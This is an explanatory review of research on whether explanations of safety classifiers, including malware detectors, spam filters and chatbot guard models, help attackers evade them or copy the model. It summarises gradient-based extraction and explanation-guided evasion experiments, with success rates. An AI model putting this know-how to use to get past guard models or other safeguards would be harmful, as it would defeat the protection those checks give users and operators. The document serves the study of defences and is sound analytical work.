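# Do explanations of AI safety classifiers help people evade them?

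## What is an explanation of a safety classifier, and who might misuse it?

A safety classifier is a model that labels a file, message or request as harmful or acceptable. Antivirus companies use these models to catch malicious software, email providers use them to catch spam and phishing, and chatbot developers use them to screen users' requests and the chatbot's answers. When a classifier blocks something, the sender usually wants to know why, as do the engineers who maintain the classifier and the auditors who check it. An explanation is any information beyond the verdict about why the model decided as it did. It can expose mistakes and help an innocent user fix or contest a blocked message, but it can also show an attacker what to change to avoid detection. How much it helps the attacker depends on the kind of explanation, who receives it, and what that person could have found out without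 it.

### Scores, thresholds and evasion

Most safety classifiers compute a score that rises with the apparent harmfulness of the input, and block the input if the score is above a threshold. A harmful input that gets through is a false negative, and a harmless input that the classifier blocks is a false positive. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful inputs but also produces more false positives. Security applications need both kinds of error to be rare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that trying to keep both rare at once leaves models more open to attack.

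There are also policies that no guard program can enforce on a language model without error, even in principle. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for a model that can produce any finite string of text. An error-free guard for such a model exists only if some algorithm can decide, for any given output, whether it breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard must either miss some forbidden outputs or block infinitely many permissible ones. Some policies do allow exact enforcement, and the theorem does not give an error rate for any real guard.

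Evasion means changing a harmful input so that a classifier passes it while it stays harmful. The attacker changes only the input, not the model or its training data. A malicious program must still run after the change, and a fraudulent email must keep its meaning. NIST cites two studies of network security in which attack methods borrowed from domains such as images produced infeasible inputs because they did not meet such requirements. Researchers demonstrated evasion against simple spam filters in 2004, and it also happens outside laboratories. More recently, a team examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that someone appeared to have built to mislead it.

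### The safeguards in question

Malware detectors take in properties of a file, such as fields in its header or the functions it calls. Spam and content filters work on text, and sometimes on images or information about the sender. Both are usually separate programs that produce a score and have a threshold the operator can adjust.

A guard model is a separate classifier, usually a language model itself, that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs. *Defensive M2S* (2026) traces the approach to Llama Guard, a 2023 model that sorted text by six categories of risk. Among later guards, WildGuard also detects whether the chatbot refused, and ShieldLM explains its verdicts. Most of the current guards that *TRACE* (2026) describes judge both prompts and replies and return a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". A guard model normally has no access to the chatbot's internal activity. The four that *Harmfulness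 Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested classified only raw text.

Developers also train many chatbots to refuse harmful requests on their own, without a separate program or a threshold that an operator can adjust. Because the "classifier" is part of the same network that writes the answers, it is harder to explain, and anyone who has the model's weights can edit it.

### One verdict, several explanations

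A small invented filter can show how the main kinds of explanation differ. It checks each input for three features. Feature A adds 2.0 to the score, feature B adds 1.0, and feature C subtracts 1.5. The filter blocks anything that scores above 1.5. An input with A and B but not C scores 3.0, so the filter blocks it. Without A, the same input scores 1.0 and passes.

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the verdict. Different methods of computing that number measure different things.

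The simplest is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly. For the example filter, the gradient is the list of weights (2.0, 1.0 and −1.5). In more complicated models, the gradient can fail to show that a feature affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is not zero.

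Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients along the way. The attributions then sum exactly to the difference between the real input's score and the baseline's. If the baseline for the example filter is an input with no features, A gets 2.0, B gets 1.0 and C gets 0, which sum to 3.0.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), works without access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of an input with parts removed, records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple model to those answers, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Fitted to the example filter's score, it would return 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. It would return nothing for C, because C is not in the input and so cannot be removed.

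SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define a feature's value as the change in the model's expected output once that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features this reduces to a short formula:

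$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

A feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value in this input and its average value. If A appears in 10% of the filter's traffic, B in 50% and C in 40%, then for an input that contains A and B but not C, A gets 2.0 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 and B gets 1.0 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. C gets −1.5 × (0 − 0.4) = +0.6, because its absence made the input look worse than average.

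| Method | A (present) | B (present) | C (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, from an empty input | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| LIME, fitted to the score | 2.0 | 1.0 | not listed |
| SHAP, with the frequencies above | 1.8 | 0.5 | +0.6 |

All four rows describe the same verdict by the same filter, but only the gradient and SHAP rows hint that C matters. So "the operator publishes feature attributions" is a vague description of what an attacker learns.

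With real models, the methods can disagree even about the features that are present. In the review *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) explained a detector's verdicts on 140 records of network traffic. By their measure, SHAP and LIME disagreed on the top three features 25.5% of the time. For one false alarm, SHAP gave the most weight to a feature that LIME gave almost none. They also found that neither method made it easy to predict how the detector would classify a slightly different record, which makes the explanations less useful to an honest analyst and presumably to an attacker too.

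A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the verdict, and it requires no account of the model's internal logic. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person whose loan application failed on an income of £30,000 and would have succeeded on £45,000. For the example filter, the obvious counterfactual is "without A, this input would have passed". Removing B instead would leave a score of 2.0, which is still too high. Adding C would also work, because it brings the score down to 1.5, which is not above the threshold. Wachter and colleagues accept that one decision may have several counterfactuals, and argue that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report. For a safety classifier, the choice of which to report also affects security, since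 adding C lets the input pass with A and B still in it.

Written explanations range from a category label ("blocked as suspected fraud") to a paragraph that a guard model writes about a particular request. They are the easiest kind of explanation for a layperson to use but the hardest to check, because a fluent explanation may not match the computation that produced the verdict.

Finally, researchers can study a model's internal workings. This is trivial for the example filter, which has only three weights and a threshold. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, and interpretability researchers look for meaningful structure among them. For example, they have found the refusal direction, a pattern in a language model's internal activity that correlates strongly with declining a request.

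### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation describes a single decision, for example that A contributed 2.0 to this input's score. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour; for the example filter, it would be the full list of weights and the threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature that matters a great deal for one input may hardly matter overall. A local explanation is therefore a poor guide to distant inputs. This limits an attacker who cares about a single input less, because small changes to that input stay in the region that the explanation describes.

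Local explanations can also expose a fault in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone who looked only at the accuracy would have missed this. The developers could use the explanation to repair the classifier, but anyone else who saw it could have used it to shift a post's classification by adding or removing such words, without changing the post's argument.

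### When is removing A honest?

Suppose the sender of the blocked input reads the counterfactual, removes A and tries again. The input now scores 1.0 and passes. Whether this is a problem depends on what A is.

The explanation and the arithmetic can be identical in three different cases. If A is the harm itself, such as a malicious attachment, the message is harmless without it and the filter is right to pass it, so removing A is an honest correction. If the message was harmless from the start and A is an innocent phrase that is also common in fraud, the block was a false positive and the sender has worked around the filter's mistake. If the message is a fraud and A is only a phrase that fraudsters tend to use, removing it is evasion because the fraud remains intact.

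Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, state the difference formally. In an ordinary attack of this kind the model's verdict changes while the true class of the input stays the same. In an honest correction the two change together. So the test is whether the revised input is still harmful, which is a fact about the world that the operator often cannot observe. (If the operator could observe it reliably, there would be little need for the classifier.)

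An explanation is therefore more dangerous when the classifier relies on features that are only loose signs of harm than when those features are the harm itself. If a filter blocks a file because of the damage the file does, explaining the block carries little risk, since the sender has to remove the damaging behavior to get the file through. The newsgroup classifier is the opposite case, because it relies on loose signs. Adding C to the example input is suspect for a similar reason. It leaves everything else in the input unchanged, so it is a true correction only if C itself makes the input safe or if the block was a mistake.

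Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time, which an evader also wants to learn. Their paper acknowledges that operators worry about people gaming the system. This worry is much more serious for a malware detector than for most lenders, because a lender deals mainly with applicants who want a loan they can repay, while a malware detector exists to stop people who want to get past it.

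### Who receives an explanation, and with what access

A review by Nadeem and colleagues sorts the people who use explanations in computer security into model users, model designers and adversaries. Designers want technical detail that helps them find faults, while users, who range from security analysts to ordinary smartphone owners, want help with a particular verdict. Adversaries use explanations in much the same way as users, but with the opposite intent. The review found that security papers sometimes provide users and designers with explanations that attackers can also see. An explanation for staff or auditors can therefore reveal much more than one for the public, including how the model behaves overall, but only as long as no one else sees it.

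It may not stay with them. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, identify five routes by which an attacker gets hold of one:

- the service returns it in answer to the attacker's own query;
- the attacker derives it without the operator's help;
- someone shares, leaks or steals an explanation meant for another person;
- the attacker has privileged access of the kind that developers have;
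- the operator releases a simplified model of the whole system.

They did not study evasion, but these routes are not specific to privacy. Limiting how often the public can request explanations does not stop someone from using a leaked audit report.

An attacker's access to the model determines what they can derive alone. White-box access means seeing the model's weights, though NIST uses the term more broadly for full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access in the narrower sense. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs, called queries, and read the answers. Gray-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights.

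With black-box access, an attacker learns more from a service that returns a numerical score than from one that returns only "blocked" or "passed". Attacks are possible in both cases. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques for misleading classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, with no explanation. An attacker may also train or obtain a substitute model to stand in for a target model that cannot be inspected. Changes to an input that mislead the substitute sometimes mislead the target as well.

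Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK*, a review of attacks on explanations themselves, divides explanation methods along the same line, into those that need the model's weights and those that need only its inputs and outputs. Gradients and Integrated Gradients need the weights, but LIME does not, so anyone who can send enough queries can produce a LIME explanation even if the operator doesn't offer one. A service can also hide its weights and still give users gradients, which for the example filter would reveal the weights. For this reason, Oksuz and colleagues argue that "black-box" alone is too vague a description of what an attacker knows, and that studies should record access to the model and access to explanations separately.

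### Falsified explanations are a different problem

A large related literature covers attacks on the explanation. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) distinguishes these from attacks on the verdict. Let $f(x)$ be the model's verdict on an input $x$, and $g(f,x)$ the explanation of that verdict. An attack on the verdict changes $x$ to $x'$ so that $f(x) \neq f(x')$. An attack on the explanation keeps the verdict roughly the same, $f(x) \approx f(x')$, but makes $g(f,x')$ differ from $g(f,x)$. In one example, an invisibly altered picture of a dog still gets the label "dog", but the highlighted regions that supposedly account for the label are completely different. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction between a "model malfunction" and an "interpretability malfunction".

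An operator may falsify an explanation to mislead the people who rely on it. A company could give auditors an explanation that makes a biased model look fair, a practice known as fairwashing. In the example filter, an operator might hide the role of A by telling a sender that B caused the block. Evaders, however, gain most from accurate explanations, so making explanations harder to falsify does not by itself prevent misuse.

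Both problems can occur in one attack. Nadeem and colleagues point out that malware authors could evade a detector while disguising the features that made the evasion work, so that an analyst who later consults the explanation looks at the wrong features.

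## How much does an explanation tell an attacker that the verdict does not?

Anyone who can send queries to a classifier learns something from the answers, even if the operator never explains them. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare an attack that uses it with one that doesn't, keeping everything else the same, including the number of queries and the attacker's background knowledge. Oksuz and colleagues call the difference marginal leakage. Few studies measure it cleanly, because researchers who add explanations to an attack often improve other parts of the attack too.

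### Why a gradient can replace many queries

The example filter from the previous section has weights of 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and −1.5 for C. When it blocks an input with A and B, the verdict gives the sender one bit of information. The score, 3.0, is more informative, but it doesn't show how much each feature contributed. An attacker who sees scores can find that out by changing one feature at a time, which takes one extra query per feature. The gradient gives all three weights at once, including the weight of C, which is not in the input.

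With three features, a gradient saves only a few queries. A small greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, so one gradient replaces 784 extra queries. It saves even more if the service returns only verdicts, because most small changes to the input don't change the verdict. Attackers can still succeed with verdicts alone. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), a paper on defending against such attacks, reports that a successful one usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries, and lists estimating the gradient as the first step of the typical attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion, likewise finds that attackers without access to the weights need more queries, because they have to infer information about the model.

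Some attackers try to estimate a classifier's gradients, and a service that publishes the gradients saves them from having to. They could have obtained the gradients anyway, at least roughly, so the explanation mostly reduces the effort an attack takes. The size of the reduction depends on the model and the explanation.

### Copying a model from its explanations

The saving is easiest to prove for attackers who want to copy a model. A linear model, such as the example filter, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a single gradient reveals it. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, compare this with the 784 ordinary queries that an attacker would need for a one-layer classifier of 28 × 28 images. (An ordinary query here returns the model's numerical output. A bare verdict would give less.)

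They also prove that an attacker can use gradients to reconstruct a small neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input. While the same units stay on, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays constant. When one unit switches, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution, so the attacker can identify the hidden units one by one from these changes. For a network with $h$ hidden units, a number of gradient queries proportional to $h \log h$ is enough to recover the whole function with high probability, however many features the input has. The proof assumes that no hidden unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

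Gradients help so much here because they give an attacker many more numbers per query. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. An ordinary query returns one number, so an attacker needs about 78,500 queries to recover the weights. A query that also returns the gradient gives 785 numbers, so 100 queries could in principle be enough.

Larger networks gave up less. Milli and colleagues trained copies of several image classifiers, with and without access to gradients:

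- For a small convolutional network that read handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, against 1,000 ordinary ones.
- For the same design on colour photographs, copying took 100 gradient queries, against 10,000 ordinary ones.
- For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two much deeper networks, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients around an input to produce a cleaner picture, leaked practically as much about the model as raw gradients. The attacker's data made more difference than smoothing. For one of the digit networks, the advantage of gradients grew from about 100-fold to at least 1,000-fold when the researchers sent random noise instead of realistic images, so an attacker without realistic data has more to gain from explanations. However, gradients helped very little when the researchers tried to copy a VGG11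 network with a ResNet-18.

Counterfactual explanations can reveal a linear model just as quickly. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that one exact counterfactual is enough if the operator measures closeness by straight-line distance. The shortest path from an input to the boundary between "blocked" and "passed" meets that boundary at a right angle, so its direction gives the relative weights. Its endpoint then fixes the threshold.

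The result changes if the operator measures distance by adding up the absolute changes to each feature instead. The closest counterfactual may then alter only one feature, and an attacker may need one more counterfactual than there are features, or 785 for the small image. Wachter and colleagues had suggested a distance of this kind because people find it easier to follow a change to a few features. Their choice also protects the model better, but it does not protect the individual decision, since the sender can use even a one-feature counterfactual to get that particular input through. Otto and colleagues also assume that the operator returns the exact closest counterfactual and that features can take any value, which is not true of on/off features like A, B and C.

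Copying a classifier can help an attacker evade it, because the attacker can test changes on the copy without the operator seeing the attempts. This works well only if the copy is accurate near the decision boundary, but Milli and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test images.

### Evasion with and without explanations

Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, measured evasion directly. They attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They took 100 images that it classified correctly and tried, with and without explanations, to make it misclassify them by changing them slightly. They tested both a service that shows scores and one that shows only the verdict. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Ranges run from the least to the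 most successful way of using the same explanation.

| Explanation | Scores visible, 1,000 queries | Scores visible, 8,000 queries | Verdict only, 1,000 queries | Verdict only, 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 20.0% | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Raw gradient | 10.0–76.7% | 46.7–83.3% | 1.7–61.0% | 46.6–100% |
| SmoothGrad | 16.7–60.0% | 26.7–66.7% | 1.7–68.8% | 32.2–98.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.7–23.3% | 23.3–53.3% | 1.7–23.8% | 32.2–76.3% |

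The largest effect is unlikely to be due to chance. When the attacker could see scores and make 1,000 queries, access to raw gradients raised the success rate from 6.7% to 76.7% with the most effective method of using them, but only to 10.0% with the least effective. With the same number of queries, one of the attacks using Integrated Gradients did no better than having no explanation. Quan and colleagues also found limited gains from LIME, and from Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM, two methods that highlight parts of an image, when the explanation showed how strongly each part of the image mattered but not in which direction.

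The two halves of the table can't be compared because the tests differed. In the verdict-only tests, the attacker had the harder task of producing a particular wrong label, but could change the image ten times as much, which made the task easier. The sample is also small. Success rates over exactly 100 images would be whole percentages, so figures such as 6.7% probably come from fewer images or from an average of several runs. A sample this small could produce a difference of three or four points by chance, but not the jump to 76.7%.

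The paper shows mathematically why a poor explanation can hinder an attacker. An attacker without an explanation estimates the gradient by probing in random directions, and the estimate can be wrong in two ways. One is variance, the scatter from random guessing, which grows with the number of features and shrinks with the number of queries. Relying on an explanation reduces the variance, and relying only on the explanation would eliminate it.

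The other is bias, a consistent error in one direction. Bias is zero if the explanation points along the true gradient, and it grows as the angle between them widens. At 60 degrees it is three quarters of what it would be at a right angle. It also grows as the attacker relies more heavily on the explanation, and more queries do not remove it.

The results fit this account. With scores visible, the attack that followed the explanation most directly succeeded on 23.3% of images with Integrated Gradients and 26.7% with SmoothGrad, whether it used 1,000, 4,000 or 8,000 queries. The attack without explanations rose from 6.7% to 20.0% over the same range. An explanation that resembles the gradient helps an attacker early on, but if the resemblance is loose, the attacker soon stops making progress. Quan and colleagues partly overcame this by training a substitute model on the explanations, which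 raised the success rate with SmoothGrad to 60.0% at 1,000 queries.

The comparison depends heavily on how good the attack without explanations is. The study's version still failed on four images in five after 8,000 queries, whereas NIST describes recent techniques that typically need fewer than 1,000. The allowed changes may differ, so the figures do not conflict, but a stronger baseline would probably narrow the gap. The verdict-only tests offer some evidence of this. An earlier attack that borrowed gradients from five other image models succeeded on 39.0% of images after 8,000 queries, about twice the plain baseline. Raw gradients from the target still did far better, at 100%.

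None of this involved a safety classifier. An attacker can slightly change any pixel in a photograph and still have a valid photograph, but malware authors and fraudsters have much less freedom to alter what they submit.

### Explanations that attackers could produce themselves

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) comes much closer to isolating what an explanation reveals beyond the verdict, though it tests copying a classifier, not evading it. The researchers started with a published attack that uses SHAP or LIME explanations to decide which queries to send next. They removed one part of the explanation at a time, on six datasets of ordinary records and five types of simple classifier, and measured how often the copy agreed with the original on new inputs.

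The ranking of features, which most people would consider the core of the explanation, made almost no difference on average. Replacing SHAP's choice of important features with a random one changed agreement by less than 0.2 percentage points across the 30 combinations. The ranking raised agreement in some combinations and lowered it in others, by around ten points at the extremes, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which.

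A less conspicuous part of LIME's output did help the attacker. By default, LIME sorts the values of each numerical feature into four ranges and reports which range an input falls in. The edges of those ranges were good values to try next, and using them raised the copy's agreement with the model by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points in the best case. But LIME places the edges at the quartiles of its background data, so they don't depend on the model. Edges that Magara and colleagues computed from the attacker's own data worked as well as the operator's, and in several cases one example per class was enough. The researchers then built an attack that uses no explanations, and on average it produced better copies than the explanation-guided original (80.1% agreement against 76.3%).

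The operator's edges were still more useful than the home-made ones when the attacker had examples from only about a third of the classes. They did better in all eight cases, by 5.4 points on average. Explanations are most useful to attackers who know little else, which agrees with what Milli and colleagues saw with random noise.

The experiment by Magara and colleagues shows that an attack that uses explanations can work well for other reasons. It does not refute the work on gradients, which come from the model's weights and give a direction and a size for every feature. The attack they examined used only the features' order of importance, and they did not test whether the size of each attribution could help. They also assumed that the attacker sees probabilities and knows what type of model to copy.

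### Is a counterfactual explanation an attack by another name?

Counterfactual explanations raise a more awkward problem, because the method that produces them is so close to the attacker's own. Researchers use the term adversarial example for an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong. To find one, a program looks for an input $x'$ that is as close as possible to the original $x$ but gets a different label:

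$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance and $f$ is the classifier. The same formula defines the closest counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Attack methods usually spread tiny changes over many features, which makes them useless as an explanation, and the resulting images do not belong to any "possible world".

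Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. They cite experiments in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make an image classifier go wrong, so the change need not be spread across many pixels. Other altered images still fooled classifiers after being printed and photographed, so they exist in the actual world. In their view, counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and differ only in what the features mean to people. "Pixel 312 was too dark" has the same mathematical form as "Your income was too low", but only the second explains anything, because people understand income.

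*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) disputes that the two are equivalent, because an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be. A classifier that never made a mistake would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, since one could alter a handwritten 3 until it really was a 9. Freiesleben also describes a smaller difference. A counterfactual has to be the closest possible alternative, whereas an attacker only needs one that is close enough.

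Freiesleben's distinction is more useful for safety classifiers. It relies on the same test that separated honest corrections from evasion in the previous section, which is whether the revised input is still harmful. Knowing what the features mean does not settle that. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a loan applicant gets past an automated system by claiming to own two more pets than they do. The feature is easy to understand, but the claim is still a trick. Browne and Swift's criterion is a good guide to whether a counterfactual will help an honest sender, but a poor guide to whether it will help a dishonest one.

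The fewer mistakes a safety classifier makes near harmful inputs, the safer its counterfactuals are to publish. High accuracy on everyday traffic does not guarantee high accuracy near harmful inputs. Freiesleben argues that for inputs with very many features, such as images, the closest input with a different label usually lies in a region with few training examples, where the model is unreliable. A search for the smallest change that flips the label therefore tends to find the model's mistakes.

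In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) proved that for models that are approximately linear around the input, the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues and two standard attack methods give identical answers under certain settings. They then tested the methods on income, bail and credit records. For neural networks trained on the bail data, the counterfactual method ranked the features to change in almost the same order as the two attacks did, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 means identical. On the income data, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.93.

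This result has two limitations. To make the comparison fair, Pawelczyk and colleagues let the counterfactual method change every feature, even those a person cannot change, such as age. A real explanation service would rule those changes out, so its answers would look less like attacks. The researchers also measured how similar the altered records were, not whether the new labels were correct, so nobody knows how many were adversarial by Freiesleben's test.

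An operator who answers every blocked input with its closest counterfactual, the most similar input the classifier would allow, is running a search much like the attacker's on the attacker's behalf, with full access to the model. If the attacker can make the change the counterfactual describes, they may need to do nothing more to evade the classifier, whereas with a gradient they would still have to work out which change to make.

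### The route matters more than the method

Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of privacy attacks and concluded that the evidence does not support ranking explanation methods by how safe they are. The attacks copied models, worked out whether a person's record was in the training data, or reconstructed private records. The risk depended most on how the explanation reached the attacker, but also on the attacker's goal and what else the attacker knew.

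An operator can limit, blur or withdraw explanations that it supplies in answer to queries, but withdrawing them achieves much less if attackers can derive their own from ordinary answers. In one study, attackers who did this kept part of the advantage that official explanations would have given them. In another, explanations that attackers derived themselves helped reconstruct private images even though the service explained nothing. If an explanation depends on privileged access to the model or its training, members of the public may be unable to carry out an attack that uses it, however alarming the attack looks in theory. The defence in that case is to control who has access, since blurring what the public sees would make no difference.

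An attack that uses explanations may succeed for other reasons. One attack in the review used explanations to find out whose data was in the training set. It far outperformed older attacks, but so did a version of it without explanations, and much of the improvement came from a better way of sending queries.

The findings on copying models are much more relevant to evasion than the privacy findings about training data. An evader can practise on a copy, but knowing whose records trained a malware detector does not help anyone disguise a file.

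The relative importance of the routes probably also changes. Someone trying to reconstruct another person's private record may need that person's explanation, and so has a reason to steal it. An evader mostly wants an explanation of a file or message they already have, and can ask the service for one or try to derive it. A stolen explanation becomes useful to an evader when it describes the classifier's general behaviour. Even then, the evader has to change the file or message, whereas the privacy attacker is finished once they have the information.

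## Have explanations helped malware evade detection in experiments?

Explanations helped malware evade detection in the experiments that compared explanation-guided attacks with alternatives, but the gain ranged from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points. It was largest when the researchers could inspect the detector they were attacking and the alternative attack was weak. No attacker in these experiments used an explanation that an operator had given to the public.

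### Why malware is a hard test

An altered malicious program is a successful evasion only if it still runs and does its harm, and one wrong byte can make it crash or behave differently.

A detector's features also depend on one another. Many detectors use a long list of these measurements of a file, and several may come from the same bytes, so an attacker who changes one changes others too. Attackers also have little room to change most features. *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that found only 17 features of Windows programs that an attacker could alter without breaking the program. The paper uses a list of 2,381 features for such programs.

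Some researchers take the easier route of altering the list of measurements instead of the file. They then run the detector on the altered list, but there may be no working program that matches it. Others alter the file itself, which is a much better test. They usually count how many altered files the detector passes, and without running every one to check, they argue that the files still work.

Most of the detectors in these experiments use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs a suspicious file in an isolated environment and records what it does (Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis*). Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a dynamic detector could still catch their altered programs, because the malicious behaviour is unchanged. Malware that evades a static detector may therefore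 still be caught by a security product that uses both methods.

### Explanations from a substitute model

Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) describe *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* as the first work to use explanations on the attacker's side. All six researchers worked for Deep Instinct, a security vendor. They used EMBER, a public dataset of measurements from a million Windows programs, half of them malicious. Their target was a detector made of 100 small decision trees, with an accuracy of 97.57%.

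The attacker in this experiment could see only the detector's verdicts, so the researchers trained a small neural network as a substitute. They used four explanation methods to find which features mattered most to the substitute's verdict on each malicious program. They then altered important features that they judged safe to change, until the real detector passed the program or the attack failed. As a control, they ranked the features at random.

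The attack depends on what they call the transferability of explainability, meaning that the features that influence the substitute's decisions must also influence the detector's. To measure this, they compared the two models' feature rankings with a score that gives more weight to the top of the list. The score is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. They also varied how much the substitute had in common with the detector. The success rates were measured on 97,570 malicious programs that the detector had caught before the changes.

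| What the substitute shared with the detector | Similarity of rankings | Success with explanations | Success with random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and all features | 0.997–0.998 | 37.7% | 36.4% |
| All features, but no training data | 0.96–0.98 | 34.4–35.1% | 11.5% |
| Some features, and no training data | 0.92–0.93 | 34.0–34.4% | 0.11% |

If the results are taken at face value, the worst-informed attacker depended on the explanations, while the best-informed attacker gained only about one percentage point from them and changed an average of 3.5 features per program instead of 4.1. This fits the previous section's findings on copying models, where explanations were most useful to attackers who knew little else.

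The random control is hard to interpret, however, because its success fell by two thirds between the first two rows, while success with explanations hardly changed. A random ranking doesn't use the substitute, so the substitute's training data should not matter. The researchers also trained the detector on half as much data in the second row, but its accuracy only fell from 97.57% to 97.23%. In the last row, some of the random changes would have been wasted on features that the detector did not use. That can't explain the drop in the second row, where the two models shared every feature.

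An attacker who works through every alterable feature will eventually try the useful ones in any order, so a good ranking should mainly reduce the number of changes, which is roughly what happened in the first row. A ranking could make the difference between 34% and 0.11% only if the attack stopped early or differed in some other way, but the description of the attack includes no limit. The substitute may also have influenced what the researchers changed each feature to, in which case the "random" attack depended on it too.

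There are also reasons to question the similarity scores. Three of the four explanation methods trace a verdict back through the layers of a neural network, but the detector was made of decision trees, and Rosenberg and colleagues do not explain how they applied those methods to it. A score of 0.998 between two such different models is surprising, given that Nadeem and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME disagreed about a single detector. For the last row, Rosenberg and colleagues gave each model a random half of the features and report that 32% of all features ended up in both halves. Two independent random halves of a list this long would have very close to 25% of all features in common.

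So 0.11% is a poor estimate of what an attacker can do without explanations. A better estimate may come from an earlier attack by another team, which used trial and error instead of explanations. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, that attack succeeded less than 25% of the time against the same detector. The two attacks differed in other ways, so explanations may not account for the whole gap between 25% and 37%.

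It is also uncertain whether the altered programs would have worked. Rosenberg and colleagues call them runnable malware, but their success rate is based on the detector's verdicts, not on whether the programs still worked. Aryal and colleagues, who later attacked a different detector, describe the 2020 attack as an attack on features, limited by the difficulty of turning altered features back into files.

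Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that advocates of more interpretable classifiers should consider the cost in security. Their experiment gives little support to this, because the attacker never saw an explanation of the detector, only of a model the attacker had trained. The operator could have kept every explanation secret and the attack would have gone ahead unchanged. (Vendors have their own reasons for secrecy. The paper mentions that they hide their designs to avoid being copied or bypassed.)

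### Explanations of the detector itself

In *Explainability Guided Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Malware Detectors* (2024), Aryal, Gupta and colleagues generated explanations directly from the detector they were attacking. This was MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file instead of a list of measurements. They collected 6,000 malicious Windows programs, trained the detector on 5,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. They report 96% accuracy, but not how many harmless programs they used or how often the detector wrongly flagged one.

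The researchers computed SHAP values for every byte, added them up over each stretch of the file, and inserted their changes where the total was highest. They report in the abstract that this worked better than choosing random locations, but their detailed results compare it only with using the stretch with the lowest total and using whichever stretch came first. The table gives the share of programs that got past the detector, for four parts of the file.

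| Part of the file | Highest attribution | First stretch | Lowest attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4% | 27.5% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 23.1% | 18.8% |

The lowest-attribution stretch is a misleading control because an attacker needs the explanation to find it and would never choose it. The first stretch is a fairer control because an attacker can choose it without an explanation. Compared with the first stretch, explanations raised the evasion rate by 5 to 30 percentage points. Some of these gains may come from very few programs. The percentages in the second and third rows match whole numbers of programs if the groups had 128 and 49 members, which would make the gains six and five programs, respectively.

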